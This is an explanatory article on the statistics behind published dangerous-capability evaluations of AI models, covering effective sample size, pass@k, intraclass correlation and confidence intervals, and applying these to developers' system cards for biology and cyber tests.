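# How published dangerous-capability results report tasks, attempts and uncertainty

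## Tasks, attempts and effective sample size

A dangerous-capability test measures whether an AI model can do things that would help someone cause serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a protected computer network. Some tests also measure whether a model could automate AI research, because that might make the other dangers arrive sooner. The tester gives the model a set of problems, often with tools such as a code interpreter or web search, and counts how many it solves. Developers test their own models before release and publish the results in a report that accompanies the new model, called a system card, model card or model report. Outside evaluators, including the research organisation METR and government institutes in the UK and the US, also test models and publish reports.

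These results matter more than ordinary benchmark scores because developers base decisions on them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each of which sets capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and deployment controls. A developer therefore cites its tests to argue that a model is still below a threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 judges that the model could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model falls short of the next threshold, at which it would replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

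OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) concludes that the model has reached the company's highest threshold in cybersecurity, but it reports several biology scores on the safe side of provisional cutoffs. In one biology test, the model has to predict which variants of a viral shell will package their DNA successfully. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.528, where 1 would be a perfect ranking, and OpenAI's cutoff was 0.600. The score alone doesn't show whether that gap is larger than chance could produce on one particular test.

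### From attempts to a score

A *task* is one test problem with its own success criterion, such as exploiting a security flaw in a program. Publications also call it an item, question, challenge or environment. An *attempt* is one independent try by a model at one task, also called a trial, run, rollout, sample or epoch. A *suite* is the set of tasks behind one reported score. Attempts at the same task can end differently because a language model picks its words partly at random, and an early choice can change the steps that follow. Each task therefore has a *per-task success rate*, the probability that the model succeeds in one attempt.

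Repeated attempts are not always independent. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the example of an expert who sends a model a hundred probes, adapting each one to the last answer. Kaur counts this as one trial. To run a second, the expert would have to start again with nothing carried over from the first.

Most suites report one of two scores. *Pass@1* is the average chance of solving a task in one attempt, and *pass@k* is the average chance of solving it in at least one of k attempts. Pass@k suits threats in which the attacker can keep trying and can tell when an attempt has worked, while pass@1 is a better measure of the model's reliability. OpenAI's scoring of ExploitBench, a suite of 41 known flaws in the V8 JavaScript engine, is close to pass@5. The model makes five attempts at each flaw and gets full credit if any of them achieves arbitrary code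 execution, meaning the model can run any code it chooses. Otherwise, it gets partial credit for the intermediate steps it reached across the five attempts. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. The sample size for that result is 41, because the 205 attempts produce only one outcome per flaw.

### An invented suite

In a hypothetical suite of 40 tasks, a model makes 10 attempts at each, 400 in all. It always solves 8 tasks, solves another 10 on 40% of attempts, and never solves the remaining 22. That makes 80 + 40 = 120 successes, or a pass@1 score of 30%. Its pass@5 score on the same suite would be about 43%, because five attempts at a task it solves 40% of the time nearly always include at least one success. A reader who compared the two scores would mistake the difference for an improvement in the model.

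The usual way to show how far luck could have moved the 30% is a 95% *confidence interval*, a range produced by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repetitions of the test. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) computes it as the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is the typical size of the chance error. The formula is uncontroversial, but it is harder to decide what counts as a repetition, that is, what would be different if someone ran the whole test again.

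Under the *fixed-suite reading*, the score describes only these 40 tasks, so a repetition uses the same tasks and only the attempts vary. Under the *task-population reading*, the score describes the wider kind of task that the suite samples, so a repetition would use 40 new tasks as well as new attempts. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls the first quantity benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. An error bar's *resampling unit* is whatever it treats as random, which may be attempts, tasks, groups of tasks or whole runs of the suite.

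The choice matters little if every task is about equally hard for the model, but a lot if the model finds some tasks trivial and others impossible. The *intraclass correlation*, written ρ, measures how much difficulty varies between tasks, as the share of total outcome variance that comes from differences between tasks rather than between attempts at the same task. When each attempt either passes or fails, the total variance in the invented suite is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21. Attempts at the same task contribute the average of p(1 − p), where p is the per-task success rate. Since p(1 − p) is 0.24 for each of the ten middling tasks and zero for the other thirty, the average is 0.06. Differences between tasks account for the remaining 0.15, so ρ is 0.15 / 0.21, or about 0.71.

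With ρ in hand it is possible to say what the 400 attempts are worth. The *effective sample size* is the number of different tasks, each attempted once, that would give as precise an estimate under the task-population reading. For T tasks with m attempts at each,

effective sample size = Tm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The effective sample size ranges from T, when ρ is 1, to Tm, when ρ is 0. When ρ is 1, every attempt at a task gives the same result as the first, so repeat attempts add no information. When ρ is 0, another attempt at an old task is as informative as an attempt at a new one. For the invented suite, the effective sample size is 400 / (1 + 9 × 0.71), or about 54.

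Going from one attempt per task to ten therefore raises the effective sample size from 40 to 54. Going to a hundred would raise it only to 56, because the formula levels off at T/ρ. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports a more extreme case, in which models rated each item ten times and the ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

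When the total number of attempts is fixed, spreading them over more tasks gives a more precise estimate than repeating the same tasks. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) works out the case where variance between tasks is five times the variance within them. In that case, 400 attempts spread over 100 tasks give a standard error 68% lower than 400 attempts spread over 10 tasks.

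### Three intervals for one score

The 30% can now carry three different error bars, all from the same 400 attempts.

| What a repetition changes | Variance of the score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts only (fixed-suite reading) | 0.06 / 400 | 30% ± 2.4 points |
| All 400 attempts, as if each had its own task | 0.21 / 400 | 30% ± 4.5 points |
| Tasks as well as attempts (task-population reading) | 0.21 / 54 | 30% ± 12.2 points |

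The ±4.5 is suspect because it is too wide for a claim about these 40 tasks and much too narrow for a claim about tasks like them, and it fits no other claim. Miller warns against pooling in this way because several answers to one question are not independent draws. It is easy to make this mistake. Even Mustahsan and colleagues, who study this correlation, recommend the pooled formula for confidence intervals a few paragraphs before they derive the variance correctly.

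The error is similar in size in real data. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, running each problem five times under each of two prompts. For the typical model, the pooled interval was too narrow by a factor of 2.05 for claims about new problems and too wide by a factor of 1.96 for claims about the fixed set. With intervals that accounted for the choice of problems, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on their leaderboard were too close to separate.

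Suppose the developer in the invented example had set its threshold at 35%. With ±2.4 or ±4.5, the whole interval is below 35%, and the developer can report that the model is under the threshold. With ±12.2, the interval extends to about 42%, and the developer can't tell from the same data whether the model is under the threshold. A claim that a model is below a threshold seems to need the task-population reading, because a threshold is normally about a capability and an attacker will not be working from the developer's list of 40 tasks. The fixed-suite reading is good enough for some other purposes, such as checking whether a new version of a model beats the old one on the same tasks.

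The task-population reading treats the tasks as a random sample from a larger pool, but test designers usually pick them by hand. Zhou and colleagues concede that the reading is an idealisation for their own benchmark, which is a run of the most recent problems. This is a fair objection, but it does not justify the narrower intervals. If the designers happened to choose unusually easy or hard tasks, the ±12.2 also leaves out that error, and the real uncertainty is even larger.

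The ρ of 0.71 from the invented numbers falls within the ranges measured on real tests. Zhou and colleagues found values from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.744, and on average their models got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems. Mustahsan and colleagues found a wider spread, from 0.30 to 0.77, on GAIA, a suite of questions that call for reasoning and tool use. The lowest value came from GPT-4o on the hardest questions, where it was right only 6.6% of the time. None of these are dangerous-capability tests, and ρ also varies with the model and with how much randomness the tester allows in its answers, so the values are a rough guide at best. They do show that the numbers of tasks and attempts are not enough to work out the effective sample size. Forty tasks with ten attempts each have an effective sample size of about 108 if ρ is 0.30, and about 42 if it is 0.95.

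### Five facts a reader needs

To judge how much evidence lies behind a published score, a reader needs to know:

1. The number of tasks. This is the least the effective sample size can be, provided the tasks are unrelated to one another.
2. The number of attempts per task. Multiplied by the number of tasks, it gives the most the effective sample size can be.
3. The outcomes per task, meaning how many attempts succeeded at each one. These fix ρ, and with it the place of the effective sample size between the two limits.
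4. The resampling unit. Without it, an error bar of ±4 points could belong to either reading or to neither.
5. How the tasks are related. Tasks that share a source tend to stand or fall together, and then even the number of tasks overstates the evidence.

Relatedness between questions is easy to overlook when there are many of them. TroubleshootingBench, one of the biology suites that OpenAI uses, has 156 questions, but they are based on only 52 laboratory protocols, with three questions for each. A model that misunderstands a protocol may well miss all three. The formula for effective sample size also applies here, with protocols in place of tasks and questions in place of attempts, and gives an effective sample size between 52 and 156. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error. Even a weak correlation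 has a large effect when the groups are big. Kaur calculates that prompts in families of 25, with a correlation of only 0.1 within each family, have an effective sample size of about 29% of their actual number.

Researchers can publish nearly all of this, and Muralidharan, Baskar and colleagues (2026) do so in *EpiBench* for a harmless subject, the analysis of data on how cells regulate their genes. They report 106 tasks, with three attempts at each task per system. The best system passed 143 of its 318 attempts, or 45.0%, with an interval from 36.3% to 53.7%. They say they computed the interval over tasks because repeated attempts at one task are not independent. Treating the 318 attempts as independent would have given a narrower interval, roughly 39.5% to 50.4%. They also report that this system passed 58 tasks at least once, 49 at least twice and 36 all three times, so readers can calculate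 ρ. They warn that some failures recur across related tasks, so the score partly reflects repeated tests of the same decision, but they do not quantify this effect.

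## Working back from a published score

When a publication leaves out some of the five facts, a reader can sometimes work them out from the numbers it prints. An error bar depends on the amount of data behind it, so a reader can calculate that amount from the error bar. The gap between two pass rates on the same suite depends on how unevenly the model's successes are spread across the tasks. Even a rounded percentage rules out some numbers of attempts. A reader can check these methods on the invented suite of 40 tasks with 10 attempts each, which has a known score of 30%, a ρ of 0.71 and an effective sample size of 54.

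### From an error bar to a sample size

Take a score p with a 95% interval of plus or minus h. Dividing h by 1.96 gives the standard error, SE. If n independent pass-or-fail outcomes lay behind the score, SE² would equal p(1 − p)/n, so

implied sample size = p(1 − p) / SE²

For a score of 30%, p(1 − p) is 0.21. An error bar of ±12.2 points means a standard error of 0.062 and an implied sample size of about 54. An error bar of ±4.5 gives about 400, and ±2.4 gives about 1,400.

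The model made only 400 attempts, so 1,400 can't be a count of observations. It is too high because the tester held the tasks fixed, which removes the variance between tasks from the error bar. In general, a value above Tm, the total number of attempts, shows that tasks were fixed. A value equal to Tm suggests that the tester treated all attempts as independent, and a value between T and Tm is consistent with letting the tasks vary. A value below T suggests another source of variance, such as resampling whole groups of related tasks. These signs can mislead at the extremes. For example, if ρ were close to zero, letting the tasks vary would also give a value near Tm.

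A reader can also calculate ρ from two of the three error bars. When tasks vary, the implied sample size n is the effective sample size, and rearranging its formula gives ρ = (Tm/n − 1)/(m − 1), which is 0.71 for n = 54. When tasks are fixed, the implied sample size is Tm/(1 − ρ), so ρ = 1 − 400/1,400, which is also 0.71. A reader who sees only the narrowest error bar, ±2.4, can therefore convert it into ±12.2, given T and m. The pooled ±4.5 can't be used to find ρ, because it depends only on the score and the number of attempts.

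Some harmless benchmarks publish enough detail to test the method. In *2D-FET-Bench*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had models draw transistor layouts on irregular flakes of material, with five attempts at each of 128 tasks. The best model in their main comparison passed 399 of 640 attempts, or 62.3%, with an interval from 55.5% to 69.2%. That interval implies a sample size of about 190, which is between the number of tasks (128) and the number of attempts (640), and a ρ of about 0.58. They computed the interval with a task bootstrap, which draws tasks at random with replacement, recalculates the score, and repeats this thousands of times to see how much the score varies. Each drawn task keeps all its attempts, so the spread already includes the random variation between attempts. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows with 20 attempts per task, uses the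 same procedure and adds no separate term for variance within tasks.

Other figures provide a check on the effective sample size of 190. The model passed 56 tasks on all five attempts and 25 on none, which leaves 119 successes for the other 47 tasks. The effective sample size would be about 171 if the model passed each of those 47 either once or four times, and about 205 if it passed each two or three times.

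The method can also show what a tester did when the text suggests something else. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend the pooled formula, but their results don't use it. On the 26 hardest GAIA questions, with 64 attempts at each, they give GPT-4o a score of 6.6% and an interval from 1.0% to 12.2%. That interval implies a sample size of about 76, far below the 1,664 attempts, so they must have allowed for variation between questions. It also implies a ρ of 0.33, while they report 0.304. Most of the difference disappears if they multiplied the standard error by 2.06 instead of 1.96, as is usual for a sample of 26.

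The published figures for GPT-5 on the 53 easiest questions don't fit together so well. An accuracy of 62.3% and a ρ of 0.774 imply an interval of nearly ±12 points, but the interval in the table is ±9.4. One of the three numbers is probably a mistake.

Other fields routinely do this kind of checking. *Fidelity of Statistical Reporting in 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies* (2020) sorts published significance tests by whether the p-value follows from the other figures. A test is inconsistent if the p-value doesn't follow, a decision error if the recalculated p-value would change whether the result is significant, and incomplete if the publication gives too little information to recalculate the p-value. Capability results could be sorted in much the same way. A decision error would be an interval that crosses the developer's threshold when recalculated.

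#### Where the inversion goes wrong

Rounding makes the implied sample size slightly less precise. If the invented suite's error bar were printed as ±12, the implied sample size could be anything from 52 to 61. Mislabelling can cause a much larger error. Some publications print one standard error after the ± sign, which here would be ±6.2. A reader who took that for a 95% interval would calculate an implied sample size of about 208 and would see no sign of the mistake, since 208 is well within the range of 40 to 400.

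The method does not work with partial credit, because p(1 − p) is the variance of an outcome that is either 0 or 1. In *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) tested models on 160 accounting tasks and scored each answer by the share of its marking criteria that it met. On three attempts per task, the leading model, Claude Fable 5, averaged 56.4%, with an interval from 52.7% to 60.2%. The implied sample size is about 670, although there were only 480 attempts. By the rule above, a reader would conclude that the tasks were fixed, but Benchek and colleagues resampled them. Partial scores vary less around their average than passes and failures do, so the interval is narrower than the formula predicts. To work back from this interval to a sample size, a reader would need the standard deviation of the task scores. Mustahsan and colleagues likewise limit their analysis of ρ to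 pass-or-fail scoring.

The method works again when Benchek and colleagues count only perfect answers. Claude Fable 5 has a pass@1 of 9.5% over eight attempts per task, with an interval from 6.0% to 13.4%. Half the width of that interval gives an implied sample size of about 240, which is between the number of tasks (160) and the number of attempts (1,280). Because the interval is slightly asymmetric, the lower arm alone would give 270 and the upper arm 217, so ρ could be anywhere from about 0.53 to 0.70.

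A single ± figure can conceal this problem. *PaintBench* (2026), a test of precise image editing, prints one half-width, the average of the interval's upper and lower arms, and gives both ends in an appendix. Its intervals are so nearly symmetric that the averaging makes no practical difference, but a reader couldn't know that from the ± figure. According to the same appendix, the intervals cover a new draw of problems within each type of editing task and treat the list of types as fixed. The paper uses "task" to mean one of these types, so the number of "tasks" is the wrong figure to compare with the implied sample size.

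Best-of-several scoring gives one outcome per task, so the implied sample size should be close to the number of tasks, T. Claude Fable 5's pass@8 of 20.1%, with an interval from 13.9% to 26.6%, implies a sample size of about 153, which is much closer to the 160 tasks than to the 1,280 attempts.

If the tester ignored relationships between tasks, none of these calculations can reveal them. The 160 accounting tasks belong to 10 fictional companies, with 16 tasks each, and tasks for the same company share many files. Benchek and colleagues resampled single tasks, so the figure of 240 depends on the assumption that sharing a company doesn't matter. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues tested a similar assumption when they compared two versions of their system, first treating all 128 tasks as separate and then combining tasks that shared a specification or a source image into 61 groups. Grouping the tasks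 widened the interval for the difference by about 10%, as much as losing about 18% of the sample would. The effect is mild, but it comes from one comparison on one benchmark.

### From two pass rates to ρ

A publication with no error bar may still give the score at two different numbers of attempts. If a model solves a task with probability p, it solves it at least once in two attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)², which is 2p − p². Averaging over tasks, and writing a for pass@1 and b for pass@2, gives b = 2a − (the mean of p²). The mean squared success rate is therefore 2a − b. Subtracting a² leaves the variance between tasks, and dividing by the total variance gives

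ρ = (2a − b − a²) / (a(1 − a))

The invented suite has a pass@1 of 0.30 and a pass@2 of 0.36. The mean squared success rate is therefore 2 × 0.30 − 0.36 = 0.24, the variance between tasks is 0.24 − 0.30² = 0.15, and ρ is 0.15/(0.30 × 0.70), or 0.71. A second attempt helps only on tasks where the model is inconsistent, so pass@2 would be 0.51 if every task had a success rate of 0.30, but only 0.30 if the model always solved 12 of the 40 tasks and never solved the rest.

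A reader needs T and m to turn ρ into an effective sample size, but not to calculate ρ itself. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, and it needs precise inputs. With both rates rounded to whole percentages, ρ for the invented suite could be anywhere from 0.66 to 0.76, which is still useful. With a pass@1 of 2% and a pass@2 of 3%, the same rounding allows almost any value from 0 to 1. Low scores are common in tests of dangerous capabilities, so rounding will often be the obstacle to estimating ρ.

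The estimate of ρ also depends on how the tester calculated pass@2. The obvious method substitutes each task's observed success rate for p in 1 − (1 − p)². *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) uses simulations to show that this method is biased, and recommends an estimator that counts how many of the possible sets of k recorded attempts contain no success. On average, the biased method would give the invented suite a pass@2 of 35.4% and a ρ of 0.74. With only two attempts per task, ρ would be 0.86.

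#### Why a larger k gives only a range

Publications are more likely to pair pass@1 with pass@5 or pass@10, which is less informative. Pass@5 depends on the averages of p, p², p³, p⁴ and p⁵, so with pass@1 known there is one equation for four unknowns. More generally, Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that if a tester makes n independent attempts at every task, the outcomes determine only the averages of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ. Testing more tasks makes the estimates of those averages more precise but doesn't reveal the averages of higher powers.

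The invented suite has a pass@1 of 30% and a pass@5 of 43%. Very different suites would produce the same two scores. In one, the model always solves about 26% of the tasks and solves each of the others on 5% of attempts, which makes ρ 0.83. In another, it never solves 57% of the tasks and solves each of the others on 69% of attempts, which makes ρ 0.56. These are the two extremes, so ρ is between 0.56 and 0.83, and the effective sample size is between 47 and 66. With pass@10 in place of pass@5, the range for ρ widens to 0.53 to 0.91.

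A reader can get a single answer by assuming a shape for the distribution of success rates. In the study of 99 programming problems, Zhou, Wen and colleagues fitted a beta distribution, a family of curves whose two parameters determine the whole pass@k curve. Pass@1 and pass@5 are enough to fix both parameters, and for the invented suite they give a ρ of 0.71. That value happens to be correct, but it depends on the assumed shape, which can be badly wrong on real data. Singh and Singh used public records with 10,000 attempts per problem to check what smaller tests would have shown. On one set of school mathematics problems, the beta model understated the failure rate at 1,000 attempts by a factor of at least 85.

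Pass@k alone gives even less information. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) shows that as k grows, pass@k approaches the share of tasks that the model has any chance of solving, however small that chance is. For the invented suite, pass@10 is 44.8%, close to the 45% of tasks with a success rate above zero. A reader with only that figure could place pass@1 anywhere from about 6% to 45% and would learn nothing about ρ. Even the share of solvable tasks is hard to estimate, since a task with a one-in-a-million success rate counts as solvable but will look impossible in any test of practical size. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) points out that some other shares are much easier to estimate. For example, a moderate number of attempts is enough to put bounds on the share of tasks that a model solves at least half the time.

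### From a percentage to a count

A score is a whole number of successes divided by a whole number of trials, so many percentages are impossible for a given number of trials. With one attempt at each of 40 tasks, the score must be a multiple of 2.5%. If another model scored 30.5% on the invented suite, it must have made more than one attempt per task. Between one and ten attempts per task, only five (61 successes out of 200) and ten (122 out of 400) can give a score that rounds to 30.5%.

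The search works best on small suites with scores printed to one decimal place. *PhysDesignBench* (2026), a test of engineering design with 26 tasks, gives a best pass rate of 19.2%, which is 5 out of 26. With 1,000 or more trials, every percentage with one decimal place matches some count, so the search gives no information. For whole percentages, this happens from 100 trials.

When several percentages share a denominator, fewer denominators fit them all. Benchek and colleagues left out runs that failed for reasons outside the model's control, such as a fault at the company serving it, so some tasks had fewer than eight scored attempts. Claude Fable 5's pass@8 of 20.1% doesn't match any count out of 160, because 32 successes would be 20.0% and 33 would be 20.6%. Between 150 and 160 tasks, only 31 out of 154 and 32 out of 159 fit. Claude Opus 4.8's pass@8 of 13.7% fits only 21 out of 153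 in the same range, and the 0.7% of tasks that it passed on all eight attempts fits 1 out of 153. Seven of the 160 tasks therefore seem to be missing from those two Opus scores.

A reader has to allow for different ways of rounding. *PhysDesignBench* reports 5 out of 16 as 31.2% and 7 out of 16 as 43.8%, although the exact values are 31.25% and 43.75%. The software apparently rounds a final 5 up or down so that the last remaining digit is even. A reader who always rounded a final 5 up would wrongly reject 16 as the denominator for 31.2%.

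The method also assumes that the score is a simple proportion, which is false if tasks give partial credit or the score averages over categories of different sizes. When tasks get different numbers of attempts, the score can also depend on how it is averaged. Suppose the tester of the invented suite had stopped after five attempts on each of the 22 tasks that the model never solved. The average over tasks would still be 30%, but the average over attempts would be 41% (120 successes out of 290). If a publication doesn't specify which average it used, the reader has to consider two sets of candidate counts. Singh and Singh note a related limitation, that their own result requires the same number of attempts at every task. If early outcomes decide how many attempts a task gets, the counts need a different analysis.

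### When the model never succeeds

Null results are important in arguments that a model is safe, but most of these methods don't work on them. If the model fails all 400 attempts, the score, p(1 − p), pass@1 and pass@2 are all zero. Every formula for ρ then becomes zero divided by zero, so the data can't show whether the 400 failures are equivalent to 400 independent observations or 40.

Zero successes in 400 attempts still put an upper limit on the success rate. If all the attempts were independent, each with probability p of success, the chance of no successes would be (1 − p)^400. That chance falls to 5% when p is 0.75%, so this is the one-sided 95% upper bound. If the model either always or never solves a given task, the chance is instead (1 − p)^40, and the bound is 7.2%, almost ten times as high.

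The right bound depends on the claim. For the average success rate on these 40 tasks, 0.75% is correct even if some tasks are much easier than others, because uneven success rates with the same average make an unbroken run of failures less likely. For tasks of this kind in general, only the 7.2% bound holds without knowing ρ, and it requires the 40 tasks to be an independent sample. If they came in eight families of five, and the tasks in each family always succeeded or failed together, the bound would rise to about 31%. Kaur's calculation of how far a null result should shift a belief also requires approximately independent trials.

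An attacker may be able to make more attempts than the tester did. Singh and Singh give a bound on pass@k for this case, using only the share of tasks with no success. For the invented null result, a one-sided version of this bound allows a pass@100 of up to 53%. The worst case is a model with the same 0.75% success rate on every task, since a hundred attempts would then solve about half of them. The same assumption gives the lowest bound for a single attempt. If the model instead always solves some tasks and never solves the rest, extra attempts don't help, and the bound stays at 7.2%.

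Published intervals can be misleading when every result is zero, because a bootstrap that resamples only zeros always returns zero. Benchek and colleagues report that five models did not pass any task eight times out of eight, and they print an interval from 0.0% to 0.0% for each. With roughly 160 tasks, the upper bound should be about 1.9%. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues had one all-zero result and left out the interval.

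The table below lists what a reader can work out from each kind of disclosure, with the answers for the invented suite. "ESS" means effective sample size, and scoring is pass or fail unless the last column mentions partial credit.

| What the publication discloses | What a reader can recover | Invented suite | What can spoil it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, number of tasks, attempts per task | Limits on ESS | 40 to 400 | Related tasks |
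| The same, plus an error bar that lets tasks vary | ρ and ESS | 0.71 and 54 | Partial credit; lopsided intervals; a standard error mistaken for a 95% interval |
| The same, plus an error bar with tasks fixed | ρ and ESS, by conversion | 0.71 and 54 | As above; too few attempts to measure variation within tasks |
| The same, plus a pooled error bar | Nothing further | 40 to 400 | Mistaking it for one of the other two |
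| Pass@1 and pass@2, with both counts | ρ and ESS | 0.71 and 54 | Rounding at low scores; a biased pass@2 |
| Pass@1 and pass@5, with both counts | A range for ρ and ESS | 0.56 to 0.83, and 47 to 66 | Attempts that are not independent |
| Pass@10 alone | A range for pass@1; nothing about ρ | 6% to 45% | Attempts that are not independent |
| Rounded percentage and number of tasks | Possible numbers of attempts | 30.5% fits 5 or 10 per task | Large suites; unequal attempts; partial credit |
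| No successes, with both counts | A range of upper bounds; nothing about ρ | 0.75% to 7.2% | Related tasks |
| Successes and attempts for every task | ρ, ESS and all three error bars | 0.71 and 54; ±2.4, ±4.5 and ±12.2 | Related tasks |

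## Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. It contains many results to which these methods can be applied, covering biology, AI research and cyberattacks. The card also covers Claude Fable 5.1, which is the same model with stricter safeguards. Anthropic published a card for Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and released the next versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Two older cards, from April and June, help to explain one of the cyber tests.

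### Tests for known biological weapons

Anthropic sorts its biology tests by two thresholds, CB-1 (help with known weapons) and CB-2 (replacing the scarce experts needed for new weapons). It already treats its recent models as above CB-1 and applies the corresponding safeguards, so sampling error in the CB-1 tests is unlikely to change a decision. The CB-1 results still show how the company reports a score close to a cutoff.

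Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long-form virology tasks, which require the model to plan a complex process for acquiring a pathogen from beginning to end. Anthropic considers scores above 0.80 notable, but it doesn't report the number of attempts or how much their scores varied, so readers can't tell whether the model's true average on the first task is above 0.80. If scores on single attempts had a standard deviation of 0.10, it would take nearly 400 attempts to narrow the 95% confidence interval to ±0.01.

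Anthropic is also unclear about which version of the model earned these scores. Early in the card, it states that it ran all the tests in this part on the final version, but a few pages later it explains that several CB-1 scores come from an earlier version without harmlessness safeguards, because refusals were lowering the scores. If Anthropic ran both versions and kept the higher score, that would raise the results slightly, and the error bars would not account for the increase.

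The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is a set of multiple-choice questions with images. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, and the average expert scored 0.221. According to the caption, the chart shows "mean values across all trials (bootstrap 95% CI)". Anthropic doesn't give the number of questions or trials, and a trial could be one answer or one run through the whole set. It is therefore also unclear whether the bootstrap resampled questions, single answers or whole runs. A reader could estimate an implied sample size from the chart's error bar, but would have no question count to compare it with.

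Anthropic does provide evidence about a different source of error, the software that runs the VCT. When Anthropic recently updated it, Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, reversing their order. Anthropic doesn't consider these shifts meaningful. That seems right, but it implies that a gap of 0.03 or 0.04 between two models isn't meaningful either.

The last CB-1 test covers ten pathogens. For each one, the model has to design DNA fragments that would assemble into the virus and get past gene-synthesis companies' screening. A design has to meet five criteria. Mythos 5.1 met all five for one pathogen, while the lower of Anthropic's two concern levels requires all ten. According to the caption, the model succeeded "exactly one time", which implies several attempts per pathogen, but Anthropic doesn't give the number. If one success is enough, the result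 is a pass@k with an unknown k.

If the ten pathogens are treated as a sample, a result of one in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.3% to 44.5%. Requiring a model to clear all ten is also demanding. A model with a 90% chance of clearing each pathogen would clear all ten only 35% of the time, if the outcomes were independent. Anthropic intends to drop the test for an unrelated reason. It increasingly doubts whether a passing design would work biologically.

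### Eight attempts at one task

For CB-2, Anthropic uses two automated tests that it developed with Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company. In one, the model receives RNA sequences with measured scores but isn't told what the scores represent. It has to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that score as high as possible. Since 2018, Dyno has given the same problem to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. Anthropic plots each model's eight attempts as separate points.

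Anthropic considers a result notable if the model's mean score is above the 75th percentile of human scores, and more notable if it is above the best human score. Mythos 5.1 scored above the 75th percentile in both prediction and design, and above the 90th in prediction. Anthropic concludes that the model "matches the top US labor-market performers" in this kind of sequence design and prediction.

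Eight attempts are plenty for a claim about this one task. If they are independent, the chance that all eight results fall on the same side of the model's true median is 2 × 0.5⁸, or 0.8%, so the range of the results contains that median with 99.2% confidence. The mean is also fairly precise, with a standard error about a third of the standard deviation between attempts.

A claim about biological sequence design in general would rest on only one task. The effective sample size is 8/(1 + 7ρ), or about 1.3 if ρ is 0.71, as in the invented suite. With 800 attempts it would still be only 1.4. The 0.71 is taken from that suite because ρ can't be estimated from a single task. The eight points show how much the model varies between attempts, but not how it would do on another dataset.

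The human scores help with part of this problem. The model and the people worked on the same data, so a percentile already accounts for how hard the task is. But this dataset may happen to suit the model better or worse than it suits people, and only results from more datasets could show whether it does.

The claim about this task also has some smaller problems. Anthropic leaves any attempt below the human median off the design charts, so a reader can count the missing points but can't recalculate the mean. The benchmark is defined by the mean, yet the text describes the design results by their median. Anthropic also points out that one attempt beat the best human at prediction. If the eight attempts had been eight more people from the same pool, one of them would have ranked first among all 65 about 12% of the time.

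In a variant of the RNA test, each model receives eight graded reports from attempts by an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, and tries to improve on them. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. The variant adds another eight attempts per model, but at the same RNA problem.

In the other test that Dyno helped to develop, the model receives 1,000 unpublished variants of a viral shell and estimates how likely each is to assemble properly. Anthropic ran eight attempts in each of five conditions, which differ in the tools and training data available. The resulting 40 attempts and 40,000 predictions per model provide far more data than the previous test, but the limit is much the same because all the predictions are about variants of one shell. Mythos 5.1 met the benchmark of outperforming a simple use of an existing protein model without having access to it. The chart again shows a point for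 every attempt. The spread of those points leaves out the error from testing only these 1,000 variants, although some of that error cancels because the protein model was tested on the same variants.

Anthropic calls both tests early indicators, "necessary but insufficient" for the ability to design new biological sequences or predict their properties. This interpretation is more careful than the comparison with the US labour market.

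### Small panels behind the CB-2 decision

Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 even though the model passed the threshold for notable capability on both automated CB-2 tests. It bases this decision on weaknesses that people noticed while working with the model, including a shortage of new ideas, poor strategic judgment and confident estimates that turned out to be guesses. The people who worked with the model are therefore the most important sample for this decision.

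A small group of experts rated how much the model helped them on a scale from 0 to 4. Two chemists rated it level with Mythos 5 and comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. The biologists' median rating was 2. Anthropic plots every rating as a dot, which is good practice with so few. Because the experts disagreed so widely, the finding that no expert has yet given a model a 4 depends heavily on which experts took part.

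Anthropic also took part in a planning exercise with Frontier Design Group. Five teams had 16 hours to devise a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' submissions apart. Frontier Design Group concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, and Anthropic agrees.

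Five teams are too few to support that conclusion. The two specialist teams could place among the five in ten ways, so even a first and second place finish would happen by chance one time in ten. The exercise therefore could not have found a significant advantage for specialists at the usual 5% level, and failing to find one is weak evidence that the gap has closed. If the conclusion is a mistake, it is a cautious one, because it credits the model with more help than the data can show.

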